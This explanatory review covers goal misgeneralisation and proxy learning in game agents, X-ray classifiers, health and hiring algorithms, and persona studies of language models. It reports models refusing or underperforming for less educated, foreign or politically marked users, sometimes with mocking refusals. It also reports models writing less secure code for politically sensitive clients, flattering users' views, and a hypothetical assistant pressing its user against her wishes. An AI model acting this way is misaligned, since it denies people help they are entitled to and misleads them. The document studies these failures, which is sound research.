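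In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key, so the proxy, collecting keys, is a means to the goal. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key makes sense, and tested it on levels with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it already had.

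Keys had never been worth anything in themselves, but they were a more plentiful sign of progress than opened chests. Shah and colleagues found a milder version in a grid world where an agent earns reward for apples and can pick up shields against monsters. The agent trained on 25-step episodes in which monsters were almost always present. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters. It still gathered some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a complete preference for shields. A learned goal may therefore lie somewhere between the proxy and the intended goal.

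### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent that ran right had at least two wrong goals. Its training method divides the network's work between an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward to expect from the current situation. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor.

Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. So the critic had learned to give high estimates to the end of the level, where there is a wall. They then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to seek the critic's highest estimates, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. Instead it ran straight through all 114 times it reached the wall, although the critic's estimate peaked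 just before it.

The actor had learned "move right" from a critic that had learned something like "be at the wall", and neither had learned "get the coin". Examining a system's parts can therefore mislead someone trying to discover its goal. The critic is the agent's most explicit record of value, yet an inspector who read it correctly would have wrongly predicted what the agent would do next. Repairing the critic alone also might not repair the behaviour, since the actor can drift from what the critic values.

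### A goal, a belief or a category?

The agent that followed the anti-expert can be described in several ways. Its goal may be to follow its partner. It may still aim to visit the spheres in the right order but believe that this partner is reliable. Or it may not distinguish between "partner" and "expert", and so treat every companion as an expert. Similarly, an assistant that trusts only engineers might aim to serve engineers, might believe that engineers are honest, or might have no concept of an honest person apart from the profile.

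The agent received a penalty at sphere after sphere without changing course, but it could still have been acting on a belief. Beliefs should yield to evidence, but how far they move depends on where they start. Suppose an observer thinks that one partner in a thousand is unreliable, and that a penalty is ten times as likely with an unreliable partner as with a reliable one. Three penalties multiply the odds that the partner is unreliable by a thousand, which brings them to about even. If the observer starts by giving unreliable partners no chance at all, no number of penalties will change that belief.

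The agent's training resembled this second case, since no partner was ever unreliable. A penalty in training probably meant that the agent had strayed from a partner who was right, so the best response was to follow more closely. Bhoopchand and colleagues describe this kind of training as building close-to-optimal inference into the network, but the inference is optimal only for the tasks it trained on. So the agent's persistence doesn't rule out a belief that its partner was reliable. But if no evidence could shift that belief, the agent would behave the same way in this test as if its goal were to follow, so the experiment can't distinguish the two.

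The tests in which the partner left are more informative. Shah and colleagues describe the agent's goal as following the other agent in their online summary, but as imitating a demonstration in their paper. These goals would lead to different behaviour once there was nobody to follow. After the partner left, the agent repeated the wrong route, which is evidence against a goal of merely staying near the partner. This behaviour fits a goal of imitation and a false belief about the correct order equally well. Bhoopchand's team also say they did not establish whether the agent remembers an order of spheres or only a path over the ground, so even the content of such a belief is uncertain.

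The agent's weights were fixed during the tests, so evidence could affect only its short-term memory. Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stopped training. It earned reward by chopping trees, which grew back faster when more of them were standing. As it became skilled, it cut down nearly all of them. Evidence did change this agent's behaviour, and it learned to leave some trees standing, but only after its reward had stayed near zero for a long time. When the experimenters removed the small chance of regrowth from bare ground, the trees died out and the agent could never recover.

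The category account fits the colour experiments best. An agent that finds yellow lines through the green grid may be unable to tell a green line from a yellow one, so it makes little sense to say that it prefers green. The account also fits some of the sphere agent's behaviour. That agent had trained only with scripted bots but still followed recordings of a human player, which suggests that its category was something as broad as "another player". The account explains less about why the agent ignored its penalties, because failing to distinguish between partners wouldn't by itself stop it from reacting to its own reward.

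### Is behaviour enough?

The behavioural definitions avoid this dispute because they depend only on what a system competently does. Langosco and colleagues tested their definition on scripted paths through a grid. The probability that a path came from a goal-directed agent was 0.9999 for one that led efficiently to the goal's old location and 0.07 for one that mostly wandered. The method distinguishes purposeful from aimless movement, but it cannot distinguish a wrong goal from a right goal combined with a false belief, because both produce purposeful movement.

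Shah's requirement that the agent be capable makes the anti-expert case less clear-cut. The intended response was to abandon the partner and find the order by exploring, but this agent could not solve the task without a partner. Shah's group list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent. The agent in the small four-sphere world did learn to experiment after much more training, but it is an open question whether a little adjustment would have taught the best imitator to do so. Still, the imitator could have done far better by standing still, so its efficient collection of penalties is hard to explain as a mere lack of skill.

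When several goals fit the same tests, the network's internal workings determine which one will govern its behaviour next, so examining them could help predict what it will do. In a more capable system, the goals could lead to very different behaviour. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to book restaurants for a user named Alice before the COVID-19 pandemic. If it only believed that she liked restaurants, it would switch to video calls when she asked. If booking restaurants had become its goal, it might know that she wanted video calls and still try to talk her out of them. Their example is hypothetical, and none of the agents described here showed any sign of knowing what its trainers wanted.

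Researchers examining the insides of these agents have so far found parts of what a goal would need, but not a complete goal. In the sphere agent's memory, Bhoopchand and colleagues found one artificial neuron whose activity showed whether the partner was present. Another was active while the agent was inside a sphere, whether or not the visit earned a reward. Neither neuron showed whether the partner was right. The CoinRun critic is closer to a goal because it assigns value to situations, but the actor didn't pursue what the critic valued. So when an internal representation looks like a goal, researchers still need to test whether the system acts on it.

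Describing how a sorting system behaves is usually enough to establish harm. Knowing why it behaves that way matters more for predicting what would change its decision. If the system has a correctable belief about engineers, it should respond to good evidence that a particular clerk is honest, but if it never had a separate category for honesty, it would have nothing to connect that evidence to. A single refusal isn't enough to tell which kind of system it is.

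### Does "misgeneralisation" assume a right answer?

One can object to the word "misgeneralised" because it suggests that the training had one natural continuation, which the agent missed. When an agent is rewarded for reaching yellow lines, its training doesn't show whether colour or shape matters. Choosing a yellow gem over a red line is then as faithful to that training as the opposite choice. On this view, the trainers gave incomplete examples, and it is wrong to blame the agent for the outcome.

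The usual reply is that the standard comes from the designers, not the data. Langosco and colleagues call the colour maze result goal misgeneralisation only if the agent was meant to collect lines. This concedes much of the objection for that experiment, because the designers could have declared either choice correct afterwards. The reply is stronger for CoinRun, because the reward rule already covered the new levels and the coin was worth the same wherever it lay. It is strongest for the anti-expert, because the reward rule kept running during the test and the agent received a score at every sphere.

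The objection still has some force. The agents that Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained differed only in their random seeds, yet they generalised from the same training in different ways, so the training procedure didn't favour any single way of generalising. A designer who calls this misgeneralisation may look for a defect in the network when the examples didn't determine how the agent should generalise.

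## Which real systems have sorted people or patients by a proxy?

Real systems have used proxies to read chest X-rays, choose patients for extra care and score job applicants. They came to rely on proxies for different reasons, so the remedies differ too. More varied examples can help a system that learned a shortcut even though its labels were sound, but not one that correctly learned to predict a poor target or copy biased decisions.

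### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They used images from a third hospital network, in Indiana, only for testing. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

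Each network's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and NIH scored 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It scored 0.815 on images from Indiana.

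The combined score can exceed both separate scores because many of the comparisons pair a sick patient from one hospital with a healthy patient from the other. With these rates of pneumonia, the sick patient comes from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH in about 73% of pairs. A rule that ignores the image and ranks Mount Sinai patients higher gets all of those pairs right. In another 25% of pairs, both patients come from the same hospital, and the rule is right half the time by chance. That adds up to about 86%, close to the rule's measured AUC of 0.861.

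A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was right for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an image to mark left or right, but it wasn't necessary. In a sample of NIH images, each divided into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

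To test whether neural networks used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. In every set, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
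| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network trained on the balanced set scored lowest at the original hospitals and highest in Indiana. A developer who picked the network with the best score at the original hospitals would have chosen the one that did worst elsewhere. Each Indiana score is imprecise because only 39 images from there showed pneumonia, but the drop from the original hospitals to Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and not for the balanced one.

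The labelling software at Mount Sinai counted an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. This was a looser standard than at the other two sites, so some of the 34.2% may reflect labelling rather than disease. But looser labels at Mount Sinai can't explain why the network also used the hospital to predict pneumonia when NIH had the higher rate. A difference in rates between hospitals seems to be enough on its own to cause this.

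The hospital did help predict the label, because patients at Mount Sinai were more likely to have a positive one. But doctors already know which hospital they work in and need help telling their own patients apart. On that task, the network did no better than its separate scores for each hospital, 0.805 and 0.733.

### COVID-19 models and the limits of adding data

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of patients without the disease from another. Anything that identified the source therefore also identified the disease, and the training data contained no cases that separated the two. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) reproduced this approach with 408 positive images, mostly from online sources such as figures in scientific papers, and 112,120 negative images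 from the NIH.

DeGrave and colleagues built a second dataset from hospitals around Valencia, Spain, expecting images from a single region to offer fewer shortcuts. But the positive and negative images still came from separate collections, made over different periods. A network trained on either dataset had an AUC of about 0.99 on new images from its own dataset, but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other.

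The drop could also have occurred because the two datasets defined a positive case differently. Images in scientific papers probably show visible signs of disease, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs may look normal. DeGrave and colleagues therefore tried counting a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The drop remained, so a shortcut is the better explanation.

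They also edited images to find out which cues mattered. When they swapped the left-or-right markers between one positive and one negative image, the network's estimate of the probability that the negative image was positive rose from about one in a million to about a half. Swapping random patches of the same size changed the estimate much less. The positive image still got an estimate of about 99%, so the marker was a strong cue but not the only one.

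The images contained real signs of disease. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another kind of network to make negative images look positive, it clouded the lungs, as COVID-19 can, but it also altered markers and image borders. They concluded that real signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of their COVID-19 detectors' performance. Even testing at a new hospital could overstate the detectors' performance, because some irrelevant cues, such as how the patient was positioned, differed between positive and negative images in the same way in both datasets.

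In both X-ray studies, the training data lacked sick and healthy patients from the same source in similar proportions. DeGrave and Janizek later recommended that every participating hospital supply data from both groups, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. They said their suggestions would not be enough to eliminate shortcuts. They also found that changing the data had a much bigger effect than changing the network's design.

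Later work on chest X-rays also suggests that shortcuts depend on how people assemble the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast predicted the label in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. It found neither shortcut in three collections curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data doesn't necessarily help, but collecting less biased data can.

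Even balanced data from many hospitals can leave a shortcut in place if those hospitals all treat patients the same way. Zech and colleagues give the example of a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. Many of the positive NIH images show the tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapsed lung and miss untreated patients. Images from more hospitals would show tubes too, so the developer would need images taken before treatment, which show a collapsed lung without a tube.

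### A health programme that used cost to measure need

American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients with complex needs for extra help. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that affects millions of patients. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, and had more signs of uncontrolled illness. Removing this disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those getting extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

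The algorithm accurately predicted future health care costs, according to *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, SCAN Health Plan's slides on the study. But cost depends on the care people receive as well as on how ill they are. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that Black patients' recorded costs were similar to those of healthier White patients. One possible reason it gives is that Black patients are more likely to have low incomes, and poorer patients tend to use medical services less, even when insured, partly because of where they live and limits on their time.

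An invented example shows why better cost prediction wouldn't help. Suppose a health system spends $2,000 a year per chronic illness on patients who can easily see a doctor, but $1,500 on those who can't. It offers extra help to anyone whose expected costs are at least $6,000 a year. Even if it predicted costs perfectly, patients with easy access would qualify with three illnesses, while the others would need four.

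More records would only make the estimate of $1,500 more precise. Adding very sick patients with poor access to care wouldn't help either, because their records would also understate their need. The health system would have to change what it predicts, perhaps to the number of active chronic illnesses. Even that measure could be biased, since people who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

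This is a misspecified goal rather than goal misgeneralisation, because the algorithm learned the target its developers gave it. Cost is a poor target for the aim stated in the slides, which is to find patients who are going to get sick and direct help to them. It would be the right target for an insurer that wants to forecast its spending.

### Amazon's résumé scores

The best-known hiring case is harder to classify because the evidence comes from a news report, not a study of the system. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018, Reuters) relied on five people familiar with the project. Amazon's team had been building the tool since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. By 2015 the company had realised that the tool wasn't rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way.

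Amazon's recruiting tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates from two women's colleges. Dastin also reports that it favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Its training data was résumés submitted over ten years, mostly by men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018).

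In the American Civil Liberties Union article *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, Goodman argues that software looking for résumés like those in its training set will almost inevitably reproduce the existing workforce. If Amazon's tool scored applicants by their resemblance to past ones, that would explain its discrimination against women, because words that appear mainly on women's résumés would be rare in the training set and so would lower the score.

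But if the tool learned to tell successful applicants from unsuccessful ones, a shortage of women isn't enough to explain the penalty. Suppose 9,000 men and 1,000 women had applied and Amazon had marked a tenth of each group as good candidates. The word "women's" then wouldn't predict whether an applicant had been marked as good, so the tool wouldn't learn to penalise it except by chance. A consistent penalty would mean that résumés with the word had received worse labels on average, perhaps because managers were prejudiced against women.

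The published accounts don't explain how the training data defined a good candidate, so we can't tell which explanation is right. If managers had wrongly rejected good women, the tool would have copied their decisions correctly, and Amazon would have needed better labels, perhaps from reviewers who didn't know the applicants' sex. If the tool only measured resemblance, Amazon would have needed a different target. Adding examples of successful women would help most if the existing labels were fair but included too few such women.

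The tool may also not have been competent enough for its failure to count as goal misgeneralisation. According to Dastin's report, it was returning results almost at random when Amazon shut the project down. It may have been both bad at the intended task and biased against women.

Amazon tried to fix the problem by making the tool neutral towards terms such as "women's", but couldn't be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool* gives this as the reason the company abandoned the tool by early 2017. Removing the word "women's" leaves verbs and other details that also hint at an applicant's sex, just as removing the metal token from an X-ray leaves dozens of regions that identify the hospital.

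### Language models that prefer machine-written résumés

An employer can now ask a general-purpose language model to compare applicants without training it on past hiring decisions. Researchers including Karvonen and Marks have tested such screening for bias by race and sex. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether the models favour applicants who used AI to write their résumés.

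The researchers started with 2,245 résumés written before language models were widely used. They removed the summary from each and asked nine models to write a new one, of typical human length, from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human-written one for the same person and chose the stronger one. The models saw only the summaries, so the test did not cover whole applications.

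Xu and colleagues measured bias as the share of pairs in which a model chose its own summary minus the share in which it chose the human-written one. Eight of the nine models favoured their own, by 26 to 98 percentage points. After adjusting for length, tone, vocabulary and similarity to the rest of the résumé, they still found a bias of 67 to 82 points in the larger models. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the 82-point bias, which corresponds to choosing its own summary in 91% of pairs.

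The quality of the summaries doesn't seem to fully explain why the models preferred their own. Xu and colleagues asked 18 people to judge pairs of summaries without knowing who or what had written them. The three models in this part of the study kept choosing their own summaries even when the judges preferred the human version. The check was small, with three judges for each comparison and 30 pairs per judge.

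Xu and colleagues call this "self-preference", though the models may have favoured machine-written text more generally. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own by 39 points. When the researchers used the human judgements as the standard of quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries over another model's. The proxy may therefore be a polished style that several models share.

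Xu and colleagues suggest that models recognise their own writing, and cite earlier research in which models that were better at this also favoured their own text more. They didn't measure recognition themselves. When they told the models to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text, the bias fell from 82 to 61 points for GPT-4o and from 79 to 30 for Meta's LLaMA 3.3. That fits their explanation, but the instruction could equally have made the models discount machine-like style in general.

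Adding the votes of two much smaller models reduced GPT-4o's bias further, to 30 points. The small models had little or no preference for their own writing, so their votes diluted GPT-4o's. But a weak judge's votes can also dilute good judgements, so this result doesn't show that the panel would choose better applicants.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool contained five people with two résumés each, one with a human-written summary and one with a summary by the model doing the screening. The model picked four of the ten. Averaged over three models, résumés with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants differ in experience as well as style, so the effect in an actual pool could be smaller.

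Many applicants only ask a model to polish what they have written. Xu and colleagues tested polished text too, and most of the models still preferred the versions they had revised, though usually less strongly. All of the models are now old, so the figures may not apply to the models employers use in 2026.

The cause of this preference is unknown because the study tested finished models and did not examine their training examples. Raters may have rewarded polished writing for its own sake during training, and the models copied that bias. Alternatively, good answers may have tended to be polished, and the models learned to use polish as a shortcut. Training on plain but excellent writing and on polished but poor writing would help with the shortcut, provided the raters judged both correctly.

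## Do language models treat people differently according to who they seem to be?

A language model that prefers machine-written résumés is reacting to how an applicant writes. Researchers have also tested whether models react to a person's politics, education, dialect, race, age or religion, usually by repeating a request and changing only what it reveals about someone. They have found many differences in treatment, some large in older models, but the gaps between groups were small in the 2026 test that came closest to ordinary use. Most of this research tested finished models without examining their training examples, so it can rarely show where a difference came from.

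### Refusing some users and not others

Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT. Each conversation opened with a short biography of the user, followed by a request that the model might refuse. Some requests sought forbidden information, while others asked for an argument or policy from the political left or right. GPT-4o then judged whether each reply was a refusal, counting a gentle change of subject as one. For the political requests, the user's declared politics made a big difference:

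| Share of requests refused | Conservative user | Liberal user |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning request | 44% | 76% |
| Left-leaning request | 68% | 40% |

These rates are high because Li and colleagues kept only requests that GPT-3.5 had refused for some but not all of 22 trial personas. The table shows how much the user's politics mattered for these borderline requests, not how often the model refused ordinary ones.

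Users who never mentioned politics got similar treatment. The researchers compared each persona's pattern of refusals with the average patterns for openly conservative and openly liberal users. GPT-3.5 treated older personas as more conservative than younger ones, and White personas as more conservative than Black ones. The more Republican a football team's real supporters were, the more the model treated a persona who declared support for that team like a conservative, with a correlation of 0.42. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often for every type of request.

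GPT-3.5 also refused forbidden information to women more often than to men, and to Asian-American personas more often than to those of other ethnic groups. These results are less certain, because refusals of forbidden information also differed significantly between two sets of biographies for the same ethnic group. ChatGPT wrote the biographies, five for each identity, and incidental details in them may explain some of the gap between women and men. Refusals of political requests didn't differ significantly between the two sets.

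A worse answer can be harder for a user to notice than a refusal. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions and 817 questions about common misconceptions, adding a short biography of the user before each question. All three models were less accurate about misconceptions when the biography described someone who had little education or was not a native English speaker. On the science questions, Claude did clearly worse for less educated users, but GPT-4's decline was not statistically significant.

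Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% from users with no biography. The other two models refused these users slightly less often than users with no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. In one refusal, Claude said the question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude was withholding knowledge it had, since it answered many of the same questions correctly for other users.

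Country of origin alone mattered less. Among highly educated users from the United States, Iran and China, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences. Claude did worse for the Iranian users and better for the Chinese users than it did with no biography.

### Judging a person described in the prompt

Language models often judge people other than their users, such as job applicants or borrowers. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested whether dialect affects these judgements. The researchers gave tweets in African American English or standard American English to 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In one part of the study, the two versions of each tweet had the same meaning. The researchers then measured which words the models predicted would come next in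 a sentence about the speaker, without mentioning race in any prompt.

In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the crime was first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. They also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. A tweet is no basis for a verdict, so the test measures what the models associate with a dialect. They might rely less on those associations if they had real evidence.

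When the researchers asked GPT-4 openly about African Americans, its top associations were positive, such as "brilliant", but its top associations with African American dialect were negative, including "suspicious" and "ignorant". Someone who tested only for open prejudice would have missed the negative associations.

*A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) comes closer to testing whether a system trusts a type of person or trustworthiness itself. The researchers described people whose competence, benevolence and integrity were each either high or low, and varied age, gender and religion independently of those qualities. This let them measure the effect of each, which would be difficult in the worked example about trust, where the profile and the quality almost always occurred together.

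One study compared 43,200 simulations by five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the answers of 1,000 people. The five scenarios included deciding how much to lend a business owner and how long to leave children with a babysitter. The models mostly responded to the person's competence, integrity and benevolence. In GPT-5's decisions, the number of babysitting hours had a correlation of 0.83 with the babysitter's competence, 0.80 with integrity and 0.51 with benevolence. For people, the correlations were 0.48, 0.43 and 0.37. These qualities mattered much less for donations, where GPT-5's highest correlation with any of the three was 0.27 and people's decisions showed almost no relationship to them.

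Age, gender and religion made little difference to most models' decisions about managers, trip guides and babysitters, but they affected decisions about money. With the three qualities held constant, most models recommended lending men about $5,000 more than women. Jewish applicants got roughly $2,000 to $14,000 more than Christians, depending on the model. For donations, a person aged 60 could get up to $1,700 more than a person aged 20. Some models were nearly neutral, so these results don't apply to language models in general.

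Lerman and Dover found weaker and less consistent demographic effects in people than in language models. But each scenario had only about 200 people, compared with about 1,700 simulations per model, so a modest human bias would have been harder to detect. The prompts also described each person's qualities. An assistant judging a real request has to infer honesty from much less information, and may then rely more on a profile.

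### Worse code for a politically sensitive client

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a difference in code quality that a client could easily miss. The security company tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights, on 50 programming tasks. It added irrelevant details to the instructions about who the code was for or where the client was based. Another language model then rated the security of the code.

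Without these phrases, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases. For an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate was 27.2%, which CrowdStrike describes as a relative increase of almost 50%. With 250 responses for each combination of phrases, that is about 68 vulnerable programs instead of about 48. The company tested 121 combinations, and the largest differences among so many tend to overstate the true effect. But it also reports statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

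DeepSeek-R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always agreed. In some of these cases, it planned the whole program in its written reasoning before refusing. The researchers ran the model without DeepSeek's app or any external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

The study has limitations. Its rating model identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 cases that a person checked, and CrowdStrike, which published the report, sells security products. The effect is an average, so any one program for a Tibetan client may be sound. CrowdStrike says it doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have trained the model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training taught the model to associate these groups with bad things in general. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) found that refusals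 by Chinese-developed models depended on domestic political context, but its design couldn't identify why, so it can't explain CrowdStrike's result either.

### Smaller effects in newer models and real conversations

Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that these effects have been exaggerated, in *No for Some, Yes for Others*. They tested 16 open models with 15 personas defined by gender, race, religion or disability. Each model had to judge how one sentence related to another, how polite a text was or how offensive it was. All the tasks were harmless, so every refusal was a mistake. The choice of model affected refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona.

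Refusals fell sharply in newer models from two of the three families. On the offensiveness task, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of requests, while Llama 3.2 3B refused 0.1%. Qwen 2.5 32B refused none. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that personas matter less as models become more capable, and that earlier work has overestimated their effect. That earlier work often covered only one model or one task, so a different model or task could have produced quite different results.

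The results are less reassuring for the third family, Google's Gemma. Gemma 7B refused 0.2% of requests to label offensiveness, but the newer Gemma 2 9B refused 13%, and nearly all of those refusals disappeared when the prompt had no persona. However, the prompts asked how "a Black person" or "a woman" would label a text. The study is better evidence about role-play than about whom a model trusts, because the model was imitating the persona rather than responding to a user with that identity.

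A model that refuses nobody can still treat people differently. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) found no refusals of career advice for any of eight identity groups, but the tone of the advice varied with the user's identity and the model. A model's reasoning may also mention an attribute that its final answer leaves out. In *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), a study of programming help, the user's nationality appeared in 30.2% of the models' reasoning but in 8.6% of their responses.

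In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 English conversations between people and language models instead of invented biographies. Participants had reported details such as their age, gender and ethnicity, but the conversations rarely mentioned these details. After each conversation, the researchers added questions about salary, health, law, politics or government benefits, then compared the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B.

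Where groups differed significantly, the gap in recommended salary between the highest and lowest groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. For the yes-or-no questions, the largest gap was just under five percentage points. Individual conversations changed the recommended salary by much more, up to $20,000. But the researchers averaged each set of 50 questions, so opposite biases on different questions could have cancelled out.

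The models may have been unable to infer much about the users. Kimi K2.6, a more powerful model, guessed seven user attributes from the conversations, but only its guesses for gender and English proficiency were better than always choosing the most common group.

The topic of the earlier conversation was the best predictor of advice. The models recommended higher salaries to people who had discussed luxury travel and lower ones to people who had discussed looking for a job. Younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower recommendations. Users in Europe and the Americas talked about pets more often, and conversations about pets made the models more likely to recommend a doctor. The topic was a proxy for age or region, even if the model never identified either. Neplenbroek and colleagues told the models to ignore the user's characteristics, but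 this helped only with the political questions.

This is the most realistic of these tests, although the conversations came from paid participants and the added questions didn't follow naturally from them. Its results on advice come only from open models with up to 27 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

### How identity reaches the model

Conversation histories and invented biographies may give different results partly because they reveal identity in different ways. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of revealing a user's age, gender or ethnicity, including names, direct statements and past conversations, using about 10.5 million responses from seven models. Average answers were similar across methods, but the gaps between groups often differed. Direct statements such as "I am a woman"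 produced more bias than subtler cues.

Whether a model appears biased can depend on how the user's gender is conveyed. On one health question, Gemma 3 27B answered yes for every gender when the cue was a past conversation, no for every gender when users stated their gender, and yes only for the man when the cue was a name. A researcher who tested only names would have reported a bias towards men that did not appear with the other two cues.

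Dialect is a subtle cue, but it can have a strong effect. In parallel work cited by Weeber and colleagues, Tonneau's group found the strongest effects for dialect and direct statements. *Safer for Whom?* (2026) describes the evidence on how reliably models interpret subtle signs of identity as mixed.

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, compared how models respond when users state their identity and when only their dialect suggests it. They asked Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B to complete 2,219 unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. In some prompts the user said he was a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Other prompts gave no biography and were written in African American English, Singapore English or standard English. Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher when the user said he was Black than when he said he was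 White.

Haq and Saldías conclude that users get better results by sounding like members of a group than by saying they belong to it, but their counts suggest that much of the apparent benefit of dialect may come from leaving out the biography. Without a biography, Gemma gave an evasive reply, such as asking for the full prompt, to 95 requests in standard English, 116 in African American English and 16 in Singapore English. African American English therefore did slightly worse than standard English. Gemma was evasive 630 times when the user said he was Black, and 848 times in total when he said he was White or Singaporean.

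### What else could explain the differences?

A model could have learned from narrow training examples to treat people differently according to their profile. Suppose that, in Claude's training, good technical answers had almost always gone to people who seemed educated. Claude could then have learned "explain technical matters to educated people", and the villager's question would be a distinguishing case. But Poole-Dayan's group didn't examine the training examples, and their results have several other possible explanations.

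The dialect results probably come from the text that models learn from. GPT-2 and RoBERTa associated African American English with negative traits although neither was trained on human feedback, so they can't have learned this from human raters. Hofmann and colleagues point out that web text contains mockery of the dialect, and argue that developers filter out open racism but not subtler prejudice. Larger models understood the dialect better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, was more positive than GPT-3 when asked openly about African Americans, but showed no significant change in its prejudice against the dialect. A model that picks up prejudice from text this way has copied a bias rather than learned a proxy from correct feedback.

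Flattery fits the political refusals better. Li and colleagues call this *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user's apparent views. GPT-3.5 was more willing to help with requests that matched what the user probably believed, whereas a model that simply favoured one side would have refused the other side's requests more often for everybody. Flattery doesn't readily explain why Chargers fans got more refusals of every kind, or why a model would lend more to a man who isn't its user.

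Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that human feedback could also teach a model to give less accurate answers to less educated users, because raters who know little about a subject may prefer answers that confirm their mistakes. That would be a fault in the labels, but the researchers didn't test for it.

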